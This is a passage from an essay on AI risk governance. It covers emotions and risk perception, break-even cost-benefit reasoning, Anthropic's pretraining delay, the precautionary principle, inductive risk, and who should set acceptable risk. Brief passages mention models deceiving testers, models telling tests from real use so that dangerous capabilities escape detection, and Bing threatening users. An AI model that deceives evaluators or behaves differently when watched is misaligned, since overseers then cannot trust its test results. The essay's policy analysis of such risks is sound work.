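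According to Roeser, people notice these things through emotions such as sympathy and indignation. She thinks an emotion is both a feeling and a judgement. Guilt, for example, includes a pang and the belief that one has done wrong. Experts who rely on numbers can therefore miss moral problems that are plain to the public.

This applies well to AI. A few companies are taking a risk on behalf of eight billion people without asking most of them. If a citizen is indignant about that, an expert doesn't answer her by saying that the chance of extinction is only 1%. He may have shown that her fear is too strong, but her indignation is about consent, on which he has no special authority. Other facts could still change her mind, for instance that her elected government had knowingly approved the work.

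Roeser thinks emotions can be wrong. She finds fear and disgust especially ambiguous, because they can point to a real problem or just express a phobia. She also thinks experts have feelings of their own, such as enthusiasm for their inventions and worry about funding, and should try to imagine themselves as possible victims of what they build. To show that fear can come from knowledge, she cites a study in which scientists were more worried about nanotechnology than the public was. Their knowledge may explain the difference, but it is also possible that most of the public had hardly heard of nanotechnology.

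Other researchers put less trust in emotions. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that judgements about respecting individuals draw on emotional parts of the brain, while weighing costs and benefits draws on parts associated with reasoning. He and the philosopher Peter Singer conclude that cost-benefit judgements are better. Roeser replies that emotion doesn't discredit a judgement. In her view, Greene's results expose a weakness of cost-benefit reasoning, which could justify sacrificing some people to benefit others.

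Roeser's reply to Greene and Singer is persuasive, but it doesn't show that people need emotions to notice unfairness. Someone could work out that a risk is unfair by asking who bears it, who profits and who agreed, without feeling anything. Roeser appeals to Damasio's brain-damaged patients, who lost their emotions and began to treat other people badly. But she also reports that they still knew it was wrong to lie, steal or kill. This suggests that people need emotions more to apply moral principles in particular situations than to know them.

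It is also hard to know how to correct a mistaken emotion. Roeser recommends facts when the mistake is factual, and sympathy, compassion and even novels when it is moral. But people sympathise more with some victims than with others. A reader who vividly imagines the victims of an AI catastrophe may not think of patients who would die waiting for a cure that AI could have found sooner. She can treat her indignation as a good reason to ask whether the risk is unfair, then answer by considering everyone affected, including those who don't move her.

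### When worry leads somewhere

Anxiety may fit AI better than fear does. The philosopher Charlie Kurth sees anxiety as a response to uncertainty about a possible threat or about what one should do. Fear prepares people to escape from a danger they have recognised, while anxiety makes them stop, look for information and think again. Since experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, anxiety fits even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. It is also useful, because there is a great deal to find out.

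On this account, anxiety stops being useful once further inquiry can't settle the question. Someone who has read both sides carefully won't find out by lying awake whether superintelligence will be controllable.

Fear seems to lead to action mainly when people think they can do something about the danger. In a 2000 review of experiments on frightening health messages, the communication researchers Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could protect themselves. When it didn't, strong fear produced the most denial and other defensive reactions. A smoker can stop smoking, but few people can do much about superintelligence on their own, so warnings about AI that don't suggest anything people can do may easily make them stop listening.

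Too little feeling can also be a problem. Roeser cites research on climate change in which people accepted the danger but felt no urgency, and argues that emotional involvement would motivate them more than detachment does. A legislator who believes Hubinger's estimate but keeps putting off reading a bill on AI safety might likewise benefit from some alarm.

For some people, though, the harm is severe. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith, a student describes becoming depressed after coming to feel both the fact of death and the danger from AI at about the same time. The student postponed exams, lost much of the motivation to work and help others, and ran a university group badly. The student also examined the arguments more closely and formed somewhat better views on AI safety, but judged the benefits much smaller than the harm.

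This is one person's experience, and the student had a history of obsessive rumination and other troubles at the time, so it is weak evidence of how common such harm is. Carlsmith's essay included a short warning about mental health, and he agreed in reply that whether a feeling tracks the truth and whether it is wise to cultivate it are separate questions. The student's advice is for people who can already act on a belief without feeling it. They have little to gain from making themselves feel it, and trying may harm them badly if they are prone to rumination.

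## How does a risk estimate become a reason for a policy?

Someone can act on a belief about AI without feeling it, but she can't decide what to do from the belief alone. A 10% chance of catastrophe might be a reason to ban a technology, to regulate it, to study it or, if nothing would help, to leave it alone. To choose among these, she also needs to know how bad the catastrophe would be, how much of the danger each policy would remove, and what people would give up for it.

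### The break-even point

Call the chance of catastrophe p and the loss it would bring L. If a measure removes a fraction r of the chance, it saves r × p × L on average. If it costs C, it is worth taking when

r × p × L > C

Dividing both sides by rL gives

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the probability at which the measure only just pays for itself.

The losses from a policy and from a catastrophe have to be in the same units, but any units will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000, and that a safety law would cause a loss of 2 and reduce the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. The law breaks even if that chance is 2 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 2%, without the law. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should oppose the law and someone who puts it at 10% should support it, though small changes to the law can make them agree.

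| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even point | Someone at 1% | Someone at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety law | 2 | One tenth | 2% | Opposes | Supports |
| Cheaper law | 0.5 | One tenth | 0.5% | Supports | Supports |
| Weaker law | 2 | One hundredth | 20% | Opposes | Opposes |

These two people's estimates of the danger differ tenfold, yet they should vote differently on only one law in three. Two people who both estimate the risk at 10% could also vote differently on a law if one thinks it would remove a tenth of the risk and the other thinks a hundredth.

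Survey researchers often ask experts for p but seldom for r. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is an exception. Its estimates for dangerous AI capabilities are 21.5% without new safeguards and 12% with them, which makes r about 0.44. But the safeguards are described too loosely for anyone to say what they would cost.

### What six weeks buys

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that he wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few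 months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled how long this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate, reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), was only two to three days. Lifland and his colleagues think the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the delay holds up one training run while the rest of the company's research continues.

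They have more hope for another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are limited because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse.

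To turn days into a value for r, we have to guess how much extra time reduces the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce it greatly. Suppose a year would halve it, and shorter delays would help in proportion. With L still at 1,000, we can work out the most it would be worth giving up for each measure.

| Measure | Delay | Share of the risk removed | Worth paying at 1% | Worth paying at 10% |
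|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 3 days | 0.4% | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 5% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 17% | 1.7 | 17 |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% would pay ten times as much for any of these measures as someone who puts it at 1%. But both would pay about 42 times as much for the 60-day wait as for the training delay, so in this example the choice of measure matters more than a tenfold disagreement about the danger.

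Counting only the days may understate the benefit of the training delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, the delay could reduce the risk by far more than three days' worth. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up very little and the delay had little effect.

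Lifland would reject the assumption that a year halves the risk. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are so great. Both men are alarmed about AI, but they disagree mainly about what a pause would achieve and what harm it would do.

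A measure can even make r negative. Another commenter on the same post imagines that Anthropic sees an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, so its staff's worry, however great, would be no reason to stop. But the argument depends entirely on the gap between 80% and 60%, and a company has an obvious interest in believing it is safer than its rivals.

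### Where the formula strains

Nobody knows what number to use for L. Someone who counts all the generations who would never be born might put it at a million instead of 1,000, and the break-even point for the safety law would fall from 2% to 0.002%. If L is infinite, the break-even point is zero, so any measure that might slightly reduce the chance of extinction is worth any finite cost. That would justify both banning AI, because it might kill everyone, and speeding up its progress, because it might stop a pandemic that would kill everyone. People usually avoid this problem by putting a limit on L or by ignoring very small probabilities. Either may be reasonable, but people can't use evidence about AI to decide how high the limit should be or which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

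The formula also treats the choice as one people make only once, but a government that passes a weak law can strengthen it later. Extinction would rule out any such correction, which is a reason to give it more weight than the size of the loss alone would suggest. A bad law is much easier to undo, though agencies and companies that have adapted to it may defend it.

C is also hard to estimate, because it includes the benefits that people give up. Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a one-year slowdown would lead to six million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a slowdown that halved the chance of extinction would on average save more lives than it lost if that chance were above 0.15%. If the slowdown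 reduced the chance by only a hundredth of its original value, the threshold would be 7.5%. Even many sceptics would therefore have reason to support an effective slowdown, while even worried people would find an ineffective one hard to justify. The calculation leaves out future generations and every benefit of AI except longer lives.

Finally, p may be unknown. This matters for a particular policy only if the policy's break-even point lies within the range of believable estimates. Someone who can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 20% can't decide about the safety law, which breaks even at 2%. She can still support a measure that removes a tenth of the risk at a cost of 0.05, because it breaks even at 0.05%, which is below her lowest estimate.

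### How exact the number has to be

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses of a probability. Predicting a catastrophe, and comparing the costs and benefits of preventing it, requires an accurate figure. Setting priorities requires only knowing which dangers are more likely than others. Coordinating people's efforts may require only a bound that they all accept, even an extreme one.

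The sceptic who puts the chance at 1% and the worrier who puts it at 10% agree that it is at least 1%, so they could pass the cheaper law together and go on arguing about the rest. Ranking the dangers isn't enough to set priorities, because a government might do better to spend its money on the less likely of two dangers if it can do more about that one.

Rowe and Beard warn that people easily misuse a figure produced for another purpose. A survey result may be good enough to show that AI deserves attention but too rough for a cost-benefit analysis. They also point out that an alarming figure may lead to precautions that make the catastrophe less likely. Anyone who puts a p into the formula should therefore check that it describes a world without the measure being evaluated, or she will count part of the benefit twice.

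Rowe and Beard say that policymakers tend to turn a range of probabilities into a single figure, such as the middle or one of the ends. One estimate they discuss puts the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%, with 90% confidence. The middle of that range could be 3.5%, which is halfway between the ends, or about 0.08%, which is the geometric mean. If a policy's break-even point were 2%, the choice between these figures would decide whether to adopt it.

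Rowe and Beard think that a wide range with a high upper end is a reason to pay more attention to a risk, though some officials may ignore the risk because nobody knows much about it. Rowe and Beard's argument is a good one for research, which is cheap, but a weaker one for expensive measures, because a person who knows almost nothing can give almost any danger a high upper end. For example, Lohn's second expert gave AI catastrophe a Plausibility of 99.7% because he had hardly any evidence against it.

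### Acting without a good estimate

The best-known rule for acting without good estimates is the *precautionary principle*. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is modest, since officials still have to work out which measures are cost-effective. A stronger version requires anyone who wants to do something that might be very dangerous to show first that it is safe. Lifland's position on AI is close to this, since he wants to prevent the development of existentially dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely.

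Sunstein's main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it rules out every option, because precautions can be dangerous too. If companies must show that building superintelligence is safe, someone can equally demand proof that letting a rival country build it first is safe.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), raises the more practical objection that early precautions rest on little evidence, so they are more likely to be unnecessary or even harmful. The plan still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe.

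However, waiting can be valuable if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5.5% because she thinks a year of research is equally likely to bring her estimate to 1% or 10%. A treaty would cost 40 and remove 80% of the risk. If L is 1,000, signing it now gains 0.8 × 0.055 × 1,000 − 40, or 4. If she waits and signs only if her estimate rises to 10%, she gains 40 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 20. So she should wait, unless the treaty would remove less than 48% of the risk a year later, for example because companies had already built more dangerous systems.

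This argument is weaker if the research may not settle anything. An uneventful year is very weak evidence, and some of what people most need to know about superintelligence may become clear only when somebody builds it. The DeepMind plan defers some risks until researchers know more about the capabilities involved. It can do so partly because it assumes that AI will improve without large sudden jumps as long as computing power and other resources grow steadily. If that assumption is wrong, the evidence could come too late to use.

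It also matters who waits for evidence. Opponents of regulation want governments to wait before they pass laws, and supporters of a slowdown want companies to wait before they build stronger models. Both can appeal to the value of information. Supporters of a slowdown have the better claim where the danger is irreversible, because a legislature can still pass a law next year, but nobody can be sure of taking back a superintelligence. Anthropic's training delay is a small example of a company waiting. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

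Another way to cope with uncertainty is to choose measures that do well whichever estimate is right. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several that might qualify, including stronger critical infrastructure and better tools for detecting AI-generated content. For example, a hospital that can survive a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a superintelligence or an amateur human hacker.

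The trouble is that the measures everyone can accept may be too weak if the danger is great. Compare a modest measure that costs 0.5 and removes a tenth of the risk with a drastic one that costs 20 and removes four-fifths. With L at 1,000, their net benefits are as follows:

| Measure | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | +0.5 | +9.5 |
| Drastic | −12 | +60 |

The modest measure is worth taking whether the chance is 1% or 10%, while the drastic one is worth taking only if it is 10%. But someone who chooses the modest measure ends up 50.5 worse off than she could have been if the chance turns out to be 10%, while someone who chooses the drastic one ends up only 12.5 worse off if it turns out to be 1%. Someone who wanted to minimize her worst possible regret would therefore choose the drastic measure, though with other numbers she might not. So if a measure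 helps whatever the risk is, that is a good reason to adopt it, but not a good reason to rule out doing more.

### Can scientists leave the values to others?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as scientists. His argument challenges the division of labour that the formula suggests, in which experts supply p and r, and everyone else decides how much the losses and costs matter. Accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work, and since evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting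 a claim *inductive risk*, and how serious that risk is depends on values.

AI companies make judgements of this kind when they test their models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Another company might have described the same results as showing no proof of danger. If wrongly calling a model safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, testers should call it safe only if they are more than 99% sure. Someone has to choose that ratio, and biologists have no special authority to do so.

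Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor inoculating a child should demand more certainty than a vet inoculating a monkey, so a scientist who simply declares the vaccine safe or unsafe can't serve both well. If she gives them the probability, each can apply their own standard.

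Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 98%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that being 98% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence. He seems right about that, since people are often more or less confident of something without first deciding how confident they are.

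But publishing a figure involves more choices than having a belief does. Suppose researchers test a model 1,000 times. It clearly deceives them 10 times, and in another 40 cases they can't tell whether it deceived them or made a mistake. The rate of deception is 1% or 5%, depending on how they count the unclear cases, and a researcher who dreads missing a danger will be tempted to count them all as deception. She could follow Jeffrey and report both figures. That works well for one choice, but a large study may involve dozens, and no reader could follow every combination.

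So Jeffrey's approach is a good aim even if nobody can follow it perfectly. A legislator can apply her own standard if she hears "we think there is a 1% to 5% chance that the model isn't safe, depending on how we count the unclear cases." If she hears only "the model is safe," she can't tell how much certainty the speaker required.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues apply much the same division of labour on an international scale. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, contributed to their report, which makes no specific policy recommendations. It aims to help policymakers with a problem Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*, which is that AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks takes time to collect. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive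 evidence.

Jeffrey would presumably have liked the arrangement, but Rudner's problem remains. The report's summary states without qualification that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough for anyone to lose control of them irretrievably. An error here could be far worse than a false alarm, so by Rudner's reasoning the writers needed very strong evidence. Yet they also write that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. The statement may well have been true when they published it in February 2026, but they could have shown readers how much doubt they had by giving a probability, or even a phrase such as "very unlikely" with a stated range.

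The dilemma is also less general than it sounds, because how serious each of the two mistakes is depends on the policy. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, requiring companies to report accidents will have created some unnecessary paperwork, while banning advanced AI for ten years may have led to the deaths of patients it could have helped treat.

The main dispute over evidence-based AI policy is how high the standard of evidence should be. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to several calls for governments to wait for better evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal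 policy".

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers find some harms much easier to measure than others, and they can't measure a disaster that hasn't happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded, and those flights made engineers more willing to neglect warnings. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers they discover, in case the documents turn up in court. A government that waits for evidence of harm may wait a long time if nobody has to look for it.

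Casper and colleagues add that industries have used demands for proof to delay action before, on tobacco and on climate change. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company, eventually called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more evidence. It doesn't show that the evidence on AI is good enough, because people also demand proof of dangers that turn out not to exist. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of Bommasani's co-authors had ties to industry that the article didn't disclose. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument about high standards.

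Their most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rules. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. *Process* regulation limits how they go about it, as when a company has to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because many of these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for regulators, such as making developers register their most advanced systems, pay for outside risk assessments, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. A government can adopt these measures without first deciding which dangers are real.

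C is small for process rules, so a low probability is enough to justify them, and the information they produce is also valuable. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is highly committal, which roughly means where C is large. They too had called for a registry of AI systems and for incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that they gave regulators no particular role in these. The two groups seem to disagree less about how to weigh evidence against cost than about how urgently governments should act. Bommasani and Casper both later helped write the 2026 report, which suggests that people can agree about the evidence but disagree about what to do.

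The case for process rules also has a gap. Casper and colleagues defend registration by arguing that the nuisance of extra paperwork is negligible compared with the whole list of AI's dangers to society. That compares C with L but leaves out r. Registering a system doesn't by itself make it safer. The benefit depends on what officials learn from the register and whether they act on it, so registration could be a waste even if the danger were enormous.

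Some critics fear the opposite, that officials will read the register and pass stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that the register wouldn't cause those laws, since policymakers would first have to find the evidence persuasive. They think it would be strange to protect a democracy from information about what it is consuming. This is a good answer to anyone who says they want policy to follow the evidence, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects voters seeing the same evidence to accept much less risk than its engineers would.

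## Who should decide how much AI risk is acceptable?

If voters and engineers can look at the same evidence and accept different amounts of risk, someone has to choose whose limit applies. American lawyers and psychologists have argued about this since the 1990s, mostly over toxic waste and nuclear power. Some wanted to give more power to experts who don't answer directly to voters, while others thought those experts would end up overruling what people care about.

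### The case for insulated experts

Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, made the best-known case for the experts in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1995, first published in 1993). He thought the government spent far too much on some small dangers and too little on large ones. Zubler (1994), a review with the same title, repeats some of his examples. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion per life. At a dump in New Hampshire, it cost an extra $9.3 million to make the soil clean enough for children to eat safely on 245 days a year instead of 70, even though the site was a swamp and no children ate soil there.

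Breyer blamed a circle of overreaction in which the public misjudges a danger and Congress responds with hasty, inconsistent laws. Regulators then have to fill gaps in the science with assumptions, so their decisions look arbitrary. People trust regulators less and demand still tougher laws. Breyer didn't expect better public education to break the circle.

Some evidence supports the first step. In the late 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's views with those of its own experts. Sunstein (2001) recounts in *The Laws of Fear* that the public's top health concerns included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, which the experts didn't rate as serious. The experts gave high risk ratings to indoor air pollution and radon, which the public ranked last. The agency's spending seemed to follow the public's priorities.

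Breyer wanted a new career path that would take civil servants through several agencies. The best would form a small central group, protected from political pressure, with the authority to move effort from small risks to large ones. He hoped the group would gradually earn people's trust through its results, as the armed forces had. He answered the charge that this was undemocratic by arguing that Congress and the public could more easily check a few clear policy choices, with published criteria, than many separate decisions.

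In *An Expanded Version of OIRA Can Ensure Democratic Accountability*, Pierce (2023) revives the idea by proposing to add scientists to OIRA. This White House office has about 45 civil servants, mainly economists, lawyers and policy analysts, who review the costs and benefits of major rules. Its reports estimate the total benefits of those rules at about six times their costs, but these are forecasts, and Pierce admits that agencies have done a poor job of checking such forecasts afterwards. He also hopes that a permanent staff would prevent sharp changes in policy whenever a new president takes office. Yet the President can replace the head of the office at any time, so it would offer little protection against a president who wanted to ignore a risk.

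Sunstein largely sides with Breyer. He holds that policy should usually follow the actual risk, not the risk people perceive, because people make predictable mistakes. But he objects to leaving everything to technical experts for two reasons. Some deaths are worse than others, so officials can't judge all risks by the numbers alone. Regulation also works badly if the public has no confidence in it.

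This is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows the actual risk. An expert body would have to choose among estimates that differ more than a hundredfold, and whoever appointed its members would largely determine which one it chose.

### What the experts might overrule

At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joe Biden called this kind of thinking "incredibly presumptuous and elitist". He said Americans already knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors did, but still feared reactors more. If he was right, the public's fear didn't come from a factual mistake that experts could correct.

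*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) makes a similar objection to Sunstein's later book on fear. According to its theory of cultural cognition, people's beliefs about danger reflect their views of how society should be. Someone who fears nuclear power may also be objecting to a society run by large companies and distant officials. An expert who dismisses her fear as an error also dismisses that objection without saying so, because a cost-benefit analysis does not account for it.

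When people use laws about risk to have the state endorse their way of life over other people's, the result can be divisive and illiberal. A dry calculation at least avoids that fight, and Kahan and colleagues concede that this may be the best defence of Sunstein's proposal.

Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is itself a way of getting facts wrong, because people adopt the beliefs of those around them and let their moral commitments distort their view of the evidence. He had written in 2001 that the task was to respond "to people's values, not to their errors". Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, still maintained that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's perceptions of risk. But they accepted that they had gone too far if they seemed to say that a democracy must respect every belief about risk, however mistaken.

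After these concessions, the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. On the Cultural Cognition Project's website (2016), Kahan later described Sunstein's remedy as shifting as much power as possible to insulated agencies, but that description leaves out Sunstein's own reservations. Neither side has a reliable way to separate value from error when both lie behind the same demand.

Suppose a woman wants to ban superintelligence because, she says, it will kill everyone. If she would no longer want the ban after coming to believe that the chance was one in a billion, her demand depends on a factual belief, and officials can reasonably ask whether that belief is true. If she would still want it, she has some other reason. She may not want machines to run society, or a few companies to hold so much power, and a lower estimate of the risk would not address those objections.

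Officials can't ask a whole country how much AI risk is acceptable and trust the replies. Cost-benefit analysts try to avoid this problem by inferring people's values from their behaviour, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. This may work for small, familiar risks. But a man's decision to work on an oil rig for higher wages doesn't show what he would accept in return for a chance that humanity ends.

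### Ignoring fear or obeying it

In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Roeser describes two mistakes that governments make with a frightened public. In the *technocratic pitfall*, officials ignore people's feelings and rely on experts' figures, which makes people more worried because nobody seems to be listening. In the *populist pitfall*, officials treat people's feelings as decisive and give in to them without discussion. Either way, nobody finds out what people are worried about or whether they have a good reason.

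Her example of the populist pitfall is Germany, which she says decided to end its nuclear programme immediately after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, without any public debate. The government did shut its oldest reactors within days. But Germans had debated nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase it out. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, so in 2011 it largely returned to an existing plan. It also appointed an ethics commission, and parliament approved the phase-out that summer, with most of the opposition voting in favour.

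One can also defend the decision as a response to evidence. Fukushima showed that a rich country with skilled engineers could suffer a meltdown, although the cause was a tsunami, which isn't a danger in Bavaria. The strongest criticism is that Germany had to replace the electricity, and, as Biden said, coal kills more people than nuclear power. Germany had more public debate than Roeser acknowledges, but that doesn't mean it made the right choice.

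In *An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk*, Roeser and Pesch (2016) propose a procedure that avoids both pitfalls. Everyone sits at a round table, instead of experts facing an audience from a stage. In a larger meeting, the moderators ask the audience questions and write its ideas on a screen. The discussion covers values as well as scientific evidence. When someone is afraid or angry, the moderator asks what they are afraid of, under what conditions they would worry less, and how they would solve the problem if they were in charge, rather than telling them to be rational.

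Roeser and Pesch think that if people are still afraid after hearing the evidence, their fear may come from something else, such as distrust of the authorities. Participants also answer one another, since a neighbour may correct a biased opinion more effectively than an expert. The organisers explain what will happen to people's contributions, and the outcome has to be open.

Roeser and Pesch illustrate the need for this with the Dutch town of Barendrecht, where the government planned to store captured carbon dioxide. Two ministers came to a local debate and told the audience at the start that its views didn't really matter because the decision had already been made. The audience was furious, and the government eventually withdrew the plan.

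This is good evidence that contempt backfires, but it only weakly supports the procedure, because nobody used it in Barendrecht. Roeser and Pesch argue that the procedure would produce fairer and morally better decisions that people are readier to accept, but they don't test this. Organisers could test it fairly easily by randomly assigning people to an ordinary discussion or an emotional one, then comparing how well they understood the facts and whether they would accept a decision they had voted against.

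Sunstein has the opposite worry, that involving the public in technical questions may simply spread fear. A controlled experiment on AI by Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues counts against this. *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford's centre on democracy and development (CDDRL), reports that participants became more supportive of AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses. But these were ordinary uses, and learning how superintelligence might escape control could easily reduce support.

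### Who decides about AI now

AI companies currently make most of the decisions about how much risk to take. Their own staff test a model and advise on the results, and their executives decide whether to release it. Anthropic chose to delay its next model by six weeks, but nobody outside the company could have made it wait a year.

Legislatures have begun to regulate AI risk. After vetoing California's AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Carnegie California (2025) cites as an example of the state's influence on policy. The act requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It sets no limit on acceptable risk, so each company chooses its own thresholds and must publish them.

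Several governments also have institutes that study AI safety. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute test leading models and report what they find, but the institute can't forbid a release. Companies, legislators and institutes all consult experts, yet hardly any public body sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

In a July 2026 poll reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of American adults supported giving the federal government the power to block a risky AI system. Only 9% thought that rules drafted by the AI industry were mainly meant to protect the public.

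A central group like the one Breyer imagined would be a natural candidate to decide how much AI risk is acceptable, but it would be harder to staff than his. A government can hire toxicologists from universities, whereas many of the people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that build them, often own shares in those companies, and can earn far more there than in the civil service. An official who hopes to return to the industry has a reason to be lenient. Amodei has promised outside evaluators employee-level access, which would help as long as someone other than the company chose and paid them.

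The politics of AI risk also differ from those in Breyer's examples, where experts were calmer than the public and giving them power would usually have meant looser rules. Many AI researchers are more alarmed about extinction than President Trump is. An expert body insulated from politics might therefore be stricter than the elected government, and some people who call for democratic control of AI might prefer the experts.

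### Risk without consent

Most people exposed to the risk from superintelligence have never agreed to it. That doesn't by itself show that the companies building it have no right to go on. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, and if everyone had to consent to every risk, a single objector could ban cars and probably most other things.

Driving seems acceptable partly because the risks and benefits are mutual. Most people who could be hit by a car also use roads, and they can vote for lower speed limits. The risks and benefits of AI are much less mutual. If AI caused human extinction, a farmer in Kenya would die too, but she puts nobody in California at similar risk and can't vote there. She might benefit from new medicines, though nobody has promised her access to them.

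Economists have another way to think about consent. Zubler, who defends Breyer's economics, says that regulators should try to reproduce the bargain that fully informed people would make if they could negotiate freely. US agencies assume that people would want roughly $10 to accept a one-in-a-million risk of death. At that rate, each person would want $100,000 to accept a 1% risk. Eight billion people would want $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual economic output.

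The figure is crude. Poorer people would settle for less money, and almost everyone would demand more per unit of risk for a large risk than for a tiny one. Some people might accept the risk for nothing because they expect AI to cure them. But the calculation gives even a market-minded economist grounds to object if companies impose a 1% risk of death on everyone and offer only the hope of future benefits.

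A slowdown also puts people at risk without their consent, such as a patient who will die unless AI finds a cure within five years. Exposing people to a new danger is arguably worse than failing to rescue them from an old one. That is a plausible defense of a company that chooses not to build something, but a weaker defense of a government that forbids others to build it. Since either choice puts some people at risk without their consent, requiring consent can't settle which to choose. It does mean that whoever decides owes an explanation to the people who may suffer as a result.

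### Asking a sample of citizens

Since eight billion people can't hold a discussion, some researchers want to ask a small, representative group. In a *deliberative poll*, a sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, discusses the subject in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The change in their answers shows roughly what people would think if they knew more. This partly addresses the problem that Sunstein and Kahan left open, because it can show which demands people still make after learning the facts. A *citizens' assembly* usually goes further and writes recommendations.

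Several groups have tried this with AI:

- In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says the organisers compared their answers with those of control groups.
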